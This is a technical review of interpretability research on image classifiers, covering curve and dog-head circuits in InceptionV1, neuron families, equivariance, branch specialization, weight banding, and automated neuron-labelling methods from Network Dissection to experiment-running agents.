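In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced the detectors back to the input. The network begins with Gabor filters, which have small striped patterns and respond to edges at a particular angle. Later layers combine these into rough line segments, then into lines and small early curves, and finally, in mixed3b, into the full curve detectors.

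The last step, from early curve detectors in mixed3a to late ones in mixed3b, is the easiest to see in the weights. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each early detector to each late one. When the two have similar orientations, Olah and colleagues found positive weights along the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative. So the late detector fires when early detectors of its own orientation are active at many points along one arc.

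A simplified example shows what the negative weights may be for. Take a late detector for arches (∩), whose weights from the early arch detector are

```
0  0  0  0  0
0  1  1  1  0
1  0  0  0  1
0  0  0  0  0
0  0  0  0  0
```

Its weights from the early detector for cups (∪) are the same grid with −1 in place of 1, and its constant is −0.5. The early detectors in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. Suppose they respond with strength 1 to their own shape and 0.4 to the opposite one.

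If an arch lies exactly along the five weighted places, the total is 5 × 1 − 5 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the late detector fires. Suppose the image instead contains a cup whose two ends lie in the outer places of the third row and whose bottom lies in the fourth row, where the weights are zero. The total is 2 × 0.4 − 2 × 1 − 0.5 = −1.7, which ReLU turns into 0. Without the negative weights, the total would have been 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the detector would have fired. The real detectors in mixed3b also lack the weak response to opposite curves found in mixed3a.

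Rotating the grid 90 degrees clockwise, and replacing the early arch and cup detectors with ones rotated by the same amount, gives a detector for the shape ")". In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show this pattern in the real weights for four detectors spaced 90 degrees apart. They chose those four for their clean weights, so the other connections are probably messier. This symmetry is an instance of equivariance, and it means that someone who understands one detector roughly understands all ten.

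Between mixed3a and the curve detectors, the network reduces the number of channels sharply, applies ReLU, and then applies the 5 × 5 filter. If W₁ is the reduction and W₂ the filter, the network computes W₂ · ReLU(W₁x), ignoring constants. The published grids instead show the product W₂W₁, which omits the ReLU.

This shortcut can hide real connections. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) give the example of units that detect object boundaries by a change from fine to coarse texture in either direction. In a minimal version, fine texture has strength h on one side and g on the other, and the unit computes ReLU(h − g) + ReLU(g − h), which is the size of the difference. Dropping the ReLUs leaves (h − g) + (g − h) = 0, so fine texture appears to have no effect in the multiplied-out weights. They also warn that each unit has a long tail of small weights that nobody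 can practically inspect, and that these weights could be an important part of how the unit works.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a similar sequence in a vision transformer. The circuit for one curve feature runs from colour contrast to lines, then to curves, then to more complex curves. This is only one circuit in one transformer, but it suggests that the sequence doesn't depend on convolution.

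### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

Researchers who understand an algorithm should be able to write it themselves, and the Circuits group tried this with the curve detectors. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network, covering hundreds of neurons over five layers. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work for the *Alignment Newsletter*, writes that the result had around 50,000 parameters and that the researcher set the weights without looking at the originals. Shah estimates that equivariance cut the amount to be understood by a factor of about 50.

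The artificial units respond much like the natural ones to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. This experiment shows that the proposed algorithm is sufficient to produce curve detectors, but other algorithms might produce similar responses to simple drawings. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses the proposed algorithm comes from reading its weights. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, a philosophical account of this kind of research, concludes that the explanation accurately reflects how the circuit is organised, which is a little too strong.

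Shah notes that the handmade detectors, unlike the originals, are not robust to colours and textures. This robustness is part of the generality claim, so the short explanation leaves out something the real network does. The robustness may come from the connections from texture and colour units, or from some of the many small weights. A harder test would replace the natural units in InceptionV1 with the artificial ones and measure the network's accuracy on photographs.

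### Left and right dog heads

Curve detectors are simple features, and a method that works for them might fail deeper in the network. *Zoom In* therefore includes a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers. ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds, so it is useful for the network to devote many units to them.

Over three layers, InceptionV1 has two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right. At each step the pathways inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between them. Units that combine a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. At the end, other units take positive input from both pathways and respond to heads facing either way.

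Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases", and they were surprised that training had found it. A cruder solution would have been to respond to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. Even the merging step preserves some geometry. The positive weights for the two kinds of head extend from the centre in opposite directions, so the snouts end up at the same point. Because of the mutual inhibition, the circuit behaves somewhat like an exclusive "or", responding less to both directions together than to either one alone. This description is incomplete, because eyes and fur also affect the final units through routes that bypass the two pathways.

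The evidence here is weaker than for curves in most respects, because a dog's head is harder to draw than an arc. It is stronger in one respect, because the group intervened on the unit itself. Olah reports that when they removed the unit for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right, as the explanation predicts. His slides give no error rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

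### The seven arguments without visualization

Olah and colleagues wrote that feature visualization "establishes a causal link". That link is weaker than it sounds, because the aim is to learn what excites the unit in photographs, and a visualization can fail to show this. Geirhos and colleagues found such mismatches in class units, not in curve detectors.

Without the feature visualizations, the evidence that curves cause these neurons to fire is hardly weaker. Drawn curves also test causation, and do so more cleanly, because the researcher changes one property of the input and holds the rest constant. The evidence that the neurons respond to curves in general always came mainly from the drawings, and the evidence that they form a family covering different orientations came mainly from rotated photographs.

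This most weakens the claim of purity, that the units respond only to curves. Visualizing the units with the diversity term was meant to find a second kind of stimulus, and it found only more curves. If that method can miss things, the evidence for purity comes largely from the photographs, which cover only what appears in ImageNet and were hand-labeled for only one of the ten units. The weights add some support, because Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second trigger among the large ones. But they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights, and they accepted from the start that the units might have some rare second trigger.

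The circuit arguments also depend partly on visualization. Interpreting the weights between two units requires knowing what both units detect, and the group commonly used visualizations to label them. If the label on an early unit is wrong, the interpretation of its weights is wrong too. The handwritten network is valuable because it avoids this problem. A person built its early units to detect lines and small curves, and combining them in the proposed way did produce curve detectors.

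None of the seven arguments shows how much the curve detectors affect InceptionV1's final classifications. The argument from use comes closest, but it relies on the weights to the next layer, not on removing the ten units and counting the photographs the network then misclassifies.

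## Neuron families and layer-wide patterns in convolutional networks

The ten curve detectors make up about 1% of the 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers. In 2020 the Circuits group sorted all of these neurons into families. A typical family has about a dozen neurons that respond to the same thing at different angles or in different colours.

| Layer | Neurons | Families that appear |
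|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Complex Gabor units, lower-frequency patterns |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines (about a quarter of the layer), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | High-low frequency detectors, black-and-white detectors, small circles and eyes, triangles |
| mixed3b | 480 | Object boundaries, larger curves, spirals, parted fur, crude heads |

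Many of these families are simple combinations of earlier ones. A Gabor filter responds to an edge only at certain positions and only when a particular side is dark. A complex Gabor unit adds up several filters of similar angle, including ones with light and dark swapped, so its response depends much less on the edge's exact position. In mixed3a, a black-and-white detector's weights from colour units are almost all negative, so it is most active when no colour is present.

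The group suspected that some families were real and described others as categories of convenience. It had studied a few neurons for months and many for only a few minutes. Many neurons in mixed3b fit no neat category, such as those that respond to some animal body part but also to many other things. Some neurons may be hard to classify because the single neuron is the wrong unit to classify. The group couldn't classify neuron 44 of conv2d1, which Gorton's sparse autoencoder later split into brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters.

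### High-low frequency detectors

Fifteen neurons in mixed3a respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. A person probably couldn't have guessed this family, unlike most of the others in the table. Schubert and colleagues (2021) studied these neurons in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, partly because they worried that the circuits approach might only work for intuitive features. "Frequency" here means spatial frequency, which is high where brightness changes rapidly across the image, as in fur or mesh, and low where it changes slowly, as in a blurred background.

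The photographs that excite these neurons often show a sharp object, such as the head feathers of a hummingbird, in front of a blurred background. The neurons can also fire where the texture changes within a single object, so they don't detect only object boundaries. Schubert and colleagues drew patterns with a high frequency on one side and a low one on the other, and varied the angle of the pattern and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the family covered the full circle.

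The weights show how the neurons do this. Let Wₖ(c, p) be the weight to detector k from channel c of the previous layer, at place p in the window. Non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of numbers with a few simple parts, gave

Wₖ(c, p) ≈ h(c) · Aₖ(p) + l(c) · Bₖ(p).

Here h and l are lists of non-negative channel strengths shared by all the detectors, and Aₖ and Bₖ are small maps of positive and negative weights specific to each detector. Tests with drawn textures confirmed that the channels in h together respond to high frequencies and those in l to low ones, mostly regardless of angle.

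Suppose a simplified detector has two positions. Its weights for fine texture are +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and its weights for smooth areas are the reverse. Fine texture on the left and a smooth area on the right give 1 + 1 = 2. Fine texture on both sides gives 1 − 1 = 0, as do two smooth sides. A smooth area on the left and fine texture on the right give −2, which ReLU turns into 0.

InceptionV1 may make this split look cleaner because the channels pass through a narrow layer just before this step, which forces the weights into a few parts. But Schubert and colleagues found the same two parts in other networks, including ones without the narrow layer.

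The next layer, mixed3b, uses the detectors mainly to find object boundaries. Of the 20 neurons in that layer with the largest weights from the family, eight help detect boundaries. One of them, 3b:345, responds to vertical boundaries whichever side has the finer texture, like the boundary units in *Visualizing Weights*. As with the curve detectors, this evidence comes from the weights, not from ablation.

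Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. In these networks and InceptionV1, the neurons lie between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. The agreement is less precise than this range suggests, since AlexNet has only eight layers and a shift of one layer would change its figure by more than ten percentage points. All four networks were also trained on photographs, which often show a sharp subject against a blurred background, so the similarity may come from the training data. A version of AlexNet trained on pictures of places had some candidates too, but this doesn't rule out that explanation because those pictures were also photographs.

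### The comparison with mouse visual cortex

Animals don't learn to see from photographs, so a similar neuron in a brain would be better evidence that the feature is generally useful. In *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, Entezari and Bair (2019) inspected all 256 units in AlexNet's second layer and judged that 36 responded mainly to boundaries between sharp and blurred regions. They predicted that visual cortex might contain such cells. The Circuits group suggested in *Zoom In* that finding such a feature in biology would be strong evidence of universality.

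The closest match so far comes from mouse V1, the first cortical area to process vision. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded thousands of neurons while showing awake mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs, then trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses. They used a form of feature visualization on this model to optimise one most exciting image for each neuron, followed by 20 images that differed as much as possible from one another but still produced at least 85% of the best image's response in the model. The next day they showed the images to the same neurons. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the best image, a little less than the model predicted.

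For many neurons, one part of the receptive field contained nearly the same pattern in all 20 images, and the rest contained what looked like different crops of one texture. To test this, Ding and colleagues built new images from a fixed part and random crops of an optimised texture. When shown to the animals, these images produced 86% of the response to the earlier varied images. Images with the texture across the whole receptive field produced only 31%, so the division into two parts matters. In about 77% of 1,200 neurons, the texture part contained higher frequencies than the fixed part, while in about 5% the fixed part contained higher frequencies.

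Ding and colleagues also filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with striped patterns and ran these images through the model. Nearly every neuron responded most to an image containing a boundary. For 39% of the neurons, only the frequency of the stripes differed across the preferred boundary, and for 22%, only their angle differed. Most simulated simple and complex cells, the textbook types of V1 neuron, preferred a single uniform pattern instead.

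The mouse neurons therefore resemble the high-low frequency detectors in pairing fine detail on one side with coarser content on the other, and in their preference for boundaries. The match is only partial, because InceptionV1's detectors combine general-purpose high- and low-frequency parts, while the mouse neurons also depend on the particular content. Swapping in a texture optimised for a different neuron reduced the response in the animals to 74%. In the model, frequency alone correlated only weakly with the response (median −0.14 for the fixed part and 0.09 for the texture part). Nobody yet knows how the mouse neurons' inputs produce the two-part structure, so the circuits cannot be compared.

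The team behind an earlier version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), suggested in its abstract that "universal visual representations" govern both biological and artificial systems. They dropped this from the published abstract, and in the discussion they write only that the two kinds of system may share the feature. The weaker wording fits the evidence better. The resemblance still carries some weight because they came across it in a general search for what excites each neuron, not in a test designed around frequency.

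### Equivariance in the weights

Like the curve detectors, the high-low frequency detectors use one pattern of weights turned to different angles. Olah and colleagues call this naturally occurring equivariance, because nothing in InceptionV1's design requires it. A function f is equivariant if

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

for every transformation g in some set. Suppose x is a photograph, f(x) lists the responses of ten evenly spaced curve detectors, and g is a rotation by 36 degrees. Rotating the photograph then has the same effect as moving each response one place along the list. The real detectors satisfy this only roughly, since they leave gaps.

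Rotated copies are most common in the early layers. Colour units come in versions for different hues up to the seventh or eighth layer, and in the middle layers many units come in mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts. Circle detectors exist at many sizes, with the larger ones in later layers. Olah and colleagues also include cases where "transformation" is more of an analogy, such as matching units for long-snouted and short-snouted dogs.

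The symmetry is easiest to see when only one end of a connection changes with angle. In an invariant-to-equivariant circuit, texture units that respond alike at every angle feed high-low frequency detectors that each prefer one angle. Rotating one detector's weights gives the weights for the next. Colour-contrast units form the reverse circuit, in which units that respond to green beside purple at various angles feed one that responds to a green centre surrounded by purple, regardless of angle. The weights have the same pattern, with inputs and outputs exchanged.

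In an equivariant-to-equivariant circuit, the features at both ends change, and the weights depend only on how the two are related:

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)),

where T applies the same transformation to both. For example, a unit for one hue has a positive weight from the earlier unit for the same hue, a negative weight from units for slightly different hues, and almost none from units for very different hues. With ten evenly spaced hues in each layer there would be 100 connections, but a person would have to understand only ten, one for each distance around the colour wheel. Rotation works similarly for lines. A horizontal line detector has positive weights from units for a colour change across the line and negative weights from units for a colour change along it. The vertical detector has the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees.

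Olah and colleagues chose their examples for clarity, so they also ran a check that didn't depend on hand-picked circuits. They trained a network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor because they made no effort to tune it, but it learned families of curve, boundary and fur detectors like those in InceptionV1. This makes it less likely that they had imagined the families.

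Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, replaced such inspection with a score. For channel c and transformation g, the score is

maxₖ corr( f(g · x)꜀ , g · f(x)ₖ ),

the best correlation between the channel's response to the transformed image and the transformed response of any channel k in the layer. In the early and middle layers, this score was higher for rotation than a score for invariance, which compares each channel only with itself. It can never be lower, because the maximum includes the channel itself, but Bruintjes and colleagues found a large gap in a small digit classifier. Smaller networks also had higher scores for shifted images, even though fewer channels mean fewer chances of a match. Among large models, the convolutional networks scored higher than the vision transformers. For rotation, the score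 in the intermediate layers had little correlation with accuracy on ImageNet, so the rotated families may be a good way to compress the data without making one network better than another.

Newer methods also look for the families automatically. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) recovered the properties along which units in InceptionV1's first two layers vary, without human labels. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), Gorton trained a dictionary to predict mixed3b's activations for transformed versions of an image from its activations for the original. The dictionary's features fell into clearer families than those from a standard sparse autoencoder. Lines and curves also had different patterns of similarity under rotation, as expected, because a line, unlike a curve, looks the same after half a turn.

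### Specialised branches

Most layers of InceptionV1 consist of four parallel branches with filters of different sizes. The branches don't share information until the layer combines their outputs at the end. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) found that related neurons tend to occur in the same branch.

The clearest case is in mixed3b, where all 30 curve-related neurons, including those for circles and spirals, are in the branch with 5 × 5 filters. That branch has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If training had scattered the 30 neurons at random, the probability of this would be

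(96/480) × (95/479) × … × (67/451) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻²³.

The first neuron has a one-in-five chance of landing in the branch, and each later one has a slightly smaller chance because the branch has fewer places left. Chance would be an extremely implausible explanation even if people had misclassified a few of the neurons.

Filter size is a more serious alternative explanation, because a larger filter may be better for curves. Voss and colleagues reply that the 5 × 5 branch of the previous layer, mixed3a, specialises in colour. That branch has only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons, but they include all nine that compare black and white with colour. The two layers contain fairly similar features, so their 5 × 5 branches should have specialised in the same thing if filter size alone determined specialisation. Voss and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which the first half of a branch learns features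 useful to the second half, and the second half learns whatever it can build from them.

AlexNet has a similar division. Its designers split the early layers in two so that training could run on two graphics processors, and black-and-white edge filters formed in one half and colour detectors in the other. The same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet and in other networks with a split first layer. Voss and colleagues also studied networks without a split, applying singular value decomposition to the absolute values of the weights between the first two layers to find the main ways in which neurons differ in their connections. The largest difference was between colour and black and white, and the second seemed to be frequency. This suggested that a layer with four branches would also divide by frequency, and a small four-branch network they built seemed to do so. Branches may therefore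 reveal a grouping that also forms without them.

Sparse autoencoders suggest that features are less neatly divided between branches. Gorton first trained a dictionary on only the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b, assuming that each feature would stay within one branch. When she trained on the whole layer, no feature lay entirely in the 5 × 5 branch. The most concentrated features had about 80% of their positive weight there, others had almost none, and many seemed to spread over several branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the original observation still holds, but a dictionary trained on one branch will miss part of what the layer represents.

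Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found a similar mixture in the next five layers. In mixed4d, the 5 × 5 branch's share of each animal-part feature was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. This is more than an even spread would give, because the branch is small, but about half of each feature is still in other branches. Colour features leaned towards a branch with 1 × 1 filters. Bozoukov selected examples and didn't classify every feature, so it isn't clear how much of each layer follows the pattern.

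### Bands in the last layer

In the last convolutional layer of many image classifiers, the weights form horizontal stripes, varying from the top to the bottom of the filter but hardly at all from left to right. Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) write in *Weight Banding* that the pattern was so uniform that they first took it for a bug. They made it visible by reducing each neuron's incoming weights to three factors and displaying these as colours.

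Petrov and colleagues attribute the bands to the global average pooling that follows them in InceptionV1, which replaces each channel's 7 × 7 grid with its average. After pooling, a channel that was active at the top of the image has the same value as one that was equally active at the bottom. To use vertical position, the network therefore has to encode it in the channels before pooling, which a filter with different weights for above and below can do. Vertical position is useful in photographs because the sky is usually at the top.

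To test this, they trained a simplified network that reliably produced bands, and changed one thing at a time. When they rotated all the training images by 90 degrees, the bands became vertical, which shows that the direction comes from the images and not from a numerical accident. When they removed the average pooling, so that the final layer of weights received all 49 positions separately, the bands disappeared. However, this also gave that layer 49 times as many weights and made the network overfit, so pooling wasn't the only difference. AlexNet, which has no such pooling, has no bands either.

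A third experiment fits the explanation less well. Petrov and colleagues averaged only across each row, which preserved vertical position for the final layer. The bands disappeared from the last convolutional layer, as expected, but the researchers were surprised that clear bands remained in the layer before it. One possible reason is that earlier pooling steps also lose some information about position.

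Petrov and colleagues then repeated the two main tests on standard architectures. Rotating the images turned the bands in InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG19. Removing the final pooling eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, but VGG19 kept similar bands, which they don't explain. The images therefore determine the direction of the bands in every network tested, but final pooling can't be the only cause of banding.

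## Naming what a unit responds to, from Network Dissection to automated agents

The Circuits group named neurons by inspecting them one at a time, which isn't feasible for networks with millions of units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the naming. It scored each unit on how well its activations outlined known concepts in photographs, and named the unit after the best match.

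### Overlap with labelled regions

The method needs photographs in which people have already labelled the pixels. Bau and colleagues merged several such datasets into one, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. The procedure for unit k is:

1. Run every photograph through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
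2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the photograph and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels form the mask Mₖ.
4. For every concept c, compare the mask with the pixels L꜀ that people labelled c, counting over the whole dataset:

IoU = |Mₖ ∩ L꜀| / |Mₖ ∪ L꜀|.

5. Give the unit the concept with the highest score, as long as the score is above 0.04.

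IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose the dataset has 10 million pixels, so the mask covers 50,000. Dogs cover 80,000 pixels, and 30,000 of these lie inside the mask. The union is 50,000 + 80,000 − 30,000 = 100,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.30. Cats cover 20,000 pixels, with 5,000 inside the mask, for an IoU of 5,000/65,000, or about 0.08. Grass covers 400,000 pixels, with 15,000 inside, for an IoU of about 0.03. The unit is labeled only as a dog detector, although cats also passed the threshold.

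The scores look low partly because the size of the mask is fixed. If the mask covered 50,000 pixels and dogs covered 500,000, even a unit that fired only on dogs could score at most 50,000/500,000 = 0.1. A unit with a low score can therefore still be a useful detector. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied a later version of the method to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Unit 150 had an IoU of only 0.09 with airplanes, but a simple threshold on it separated ImageNet's airplanes from its other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy. The network had never had "airplane" as a label.

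The number of units that get a label depends on the cut-off of 0.04, which is arbitrary. The ranking of networks is less sensitive to the cut-off. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) counted the distinct concepts matched in the last convolutional layer and found the most in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. VGG had the most relative to the number of units in the layer. In the VGG-16 scene classifier, the 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 93 distinct concepts, 51 of them objects.

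People agreed with many of the automatic labels. For the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, raters had accepted human-written descriptions of 194 of the 256 units. For these units, they judged 71% of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden has few words for simple patterns. One unit that people described as "horizontal lines" was labeled "crosswalk".

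### Are single units special?

An earlier study had found individual units no more interpretable than random combinations of units. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the 256 activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. A rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it exactly, but the number of distinct concepts that units responded to fell by 80%. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above, the network was about as accurate with the rotation (51.7%) as without it (51.9%).

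This is good evidence that training aligns concepts with individual units much more than chance would. But the comparison was only with random directions, so a direction learned by a sparse autoencoder might match a concept better than any unit does.

### Removing the units

A unit can match a concept without the network making much use of it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, raised this objection by removing units and comparing the damage with each unit's class selectivity,

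(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for the others. In convolutional networks, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units may not be necessary for good performance.

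Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. In a scene classifier, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. The largest drop among 365 classes will always look large next to the average, but the classes that lost the most accuracy matched what the units responded to. Both findings can be true, because a unit that matters to three classes hardly affects an average over 365.

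The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues extended this to groups of units. They ranked VGG-16's units by how much removing each one hurt the recognition of ski resorts. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. On new photographs, the intact network distinguished ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy. Removing the top four units reduced accuracy to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Keeping only those 20 and removing the other 492 gave an accuracy of 77.7%.

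These experiments show that the network relies mostly on a few units to recognize a class. They are weaker evidence for the labels, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much removing them hurt performance and looked at the labels afterwards. The team tested the labels more directly in a generative adversarial network (GAN) that turns random numbers into pictures of churches. They switched off the 20 units that overlapped most with trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, the buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings but almost never to the sky.

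*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) explains that removing such units tests only what an already trained network relies on, not whether networks need to develop them. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos instead penalised class selectivity during training, and found that networks didn't need it and sometimes did better without it. So one network may depend on its bed unit while another recognises bedrooms without one.

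### Formulas and captions

A single word is often too crude a label. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept Broden's concepts but joined them with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try them all, so their search starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each by one more concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. For the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One unit whose single-concept label was "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields.

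Part of that rise is automatic, because a longer formula has more ways to fit the data. Mu and Andreas therefore inspected 128 units and judged that 69% combined concepts meaningfully, while 31% were polysemantic. Even a meaningful formula can be hard to read. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a detector for vertical rails, which have no label in Broden.

Later work has addressed several limits of this approach. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) finds formulas for different ranges of activation, so the labels cover more than a unit's strongest responses. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) aims to remove the fixed vocabulary, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) improves the search for formulas, which could previously miss the best one.

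Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, gave up formulas for ordinary phrases. Their system, MILAN, takes the 15 images that activate a unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and writes a caption for what they share. To train it, they collected 60,000 descriptions of 20,000 units from people who saw the same kind of image sets. MILAN picks the description d with the highest

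log p(d | E) − λ log p(d),

where E is the set of images, p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe them with d, and p(d) is the probability of d for any unit at all. The second term favours specific phrases. Suppose a unit responds to grass near animals. A person would write "animals" with probability 0.10 and "grass near animals" with probability 0.08, but the phrases' probabilities across all units are 0.05 and 0.001. With λ = 0.2, as in the paper, the scores are −1.70 and −1.14, and the longer phrase wins.

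MILAN's descriptions matched human descriptions more closely than those from Network Dissection or the logical formulas did. But people wrote their descriptions from the same top-activating images that MILAN used, so agreement only shows that MILAN describes those images as a person would. Both descriptions could still be wrong about the unit. MILAN also makes obvious mistakes, such as calling a set of images with brass instruments "noodle dishes" and leaving out the cupcakes for a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes.

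The best evidence for MILAN's labels comes from using them to edit a classifier. Hernandez and colleagues trained the classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner, then tested it on photographs with random class names. MILAN described 300 of the 1,024 units examined as responding to text. Removing 13 of these raised test accuracy from 58.8% to 63.7%. Removing units chosen in the same way but without the labels raised it by less than 1 percentage point.

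### Labels from CLIP

MILAN depends on tens of thousands of human descriptions. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) instead names units using CLIP, which has already learned to match images with text, so it needs no further training. The method embeds a set of photographs and a list of candidate words, usually the 20,000 most common in English, and computes how well each word matches each photograph. It also records the unit's average activation on each photograph. The label is the word that best matches the 100 photographs that activate the unit most, after lowering the scores of words that also match the top photographs of many other units.

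CLIP-Dissect took under four minutes to label the units in five layers of ResNet-50, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and more than four hours for Network Dissection. For the output units, whose correct names are known, it picked the right name from 1,000 class names 95% of the time. Hidden units are harder to name, and in a check of 500 of them, 65.5% of the descriptions were a good match on average.

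CLIP-Dissect found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units in ResNet-50's output layer, even with photographs from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs. This is useful, but it also means that a label can name something that appears in none of the photographs it is based on. CLIP compares whole photographs with words, so it doesn't show which part of the picture activated the unit, and it may do badly on specialised images such as those from astronomy.

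*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* represents each neuron as a vector in the space of a model like CLIP, so a neuron can be described without a word. An auditor can then search a network for neurons related to a topic, or compare the neurons of two networks. The quality of the search is limited by the model that supplies the space. Researchers also use CLIP's shared space to describe the attention heads of CLIP itself.

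### Agents that run experiments

To tell whether a unit detects dogs or grass, a person would look for a photograph of a dog on sand. MAIA, a vision-language model that Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, can run such tests itself. It writes code to find the images that activate the unit most, generate images from text, edit existing ones, and measure the unit's response. It can therefore create images of a dog on sand and an empty lawn and compare the unit's responses to them.

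*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA with SAIA, a system that can reuse the results of earlier experiments in later code. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA-style agent to label units, including the features of sparse autoencoders. Its instructions call for experiments with one to three images each, and the agent must answer after 25 rounds if it hasn't already stopped.

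Unlike the earlier labelling methods, these experiments give causal evidence about what makes a unit fire. They can still mislead, because the agent tests only the hypotheses it comes up with. If ten generated dogs all excite the unit, the agent has little reason to try a car wheel, which might also excite it. An agent for language models in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) has to write down three to five hypotheses in every round, which seems a sensible precaution. The experiments can also mislead because the image generator may add details that weren't in the prompt, such as grass. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies the same approach to neurons in monkeys' visual cortex, using a model of the neurons that can respond to millions of images.

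### When is a description correct?

Most of these methods came with their own test, and the tests use different criteria for a good description. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, propose that a description should let a person predict which inputs activate the unit strongly and which don't. A common test shows people the most activating images and asks whether the description fits. An overly general description can pass because the test doesn't check whether it also fits images that don't activate the unit strongly.

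They give the example of a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It fires for the dogs and the cat. These are all animals, so "animal" has perfect recall, the share of activating images that fit the description. "Dog" has perfect precision, the share of images fitting the description that activate the unit. Only "pet" has a perfect IoU, while "dog" gets 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

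Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks, using units with a known concept. The first deletes a random half of the concept's labels to imitate a description that is too specific. The second doubles the number of labels at random to imitate one that is too general. A sound metric's score should fall in both checks. The table gives the share of units for which the score fell, averaged over several vision and language models.

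| Metric | What it measures | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of activating images that fit the description | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | Share of fitting images that activate the unit | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | Share of all images on which description and unit agree | 24% | 70% |
| Mean activation difference | Average activation on fitting images minus that on the rest | 60% | 99% |
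| IoU | Overlap between fitting and activating images | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | Linear agreement between labels and activations | 99% | 100% |

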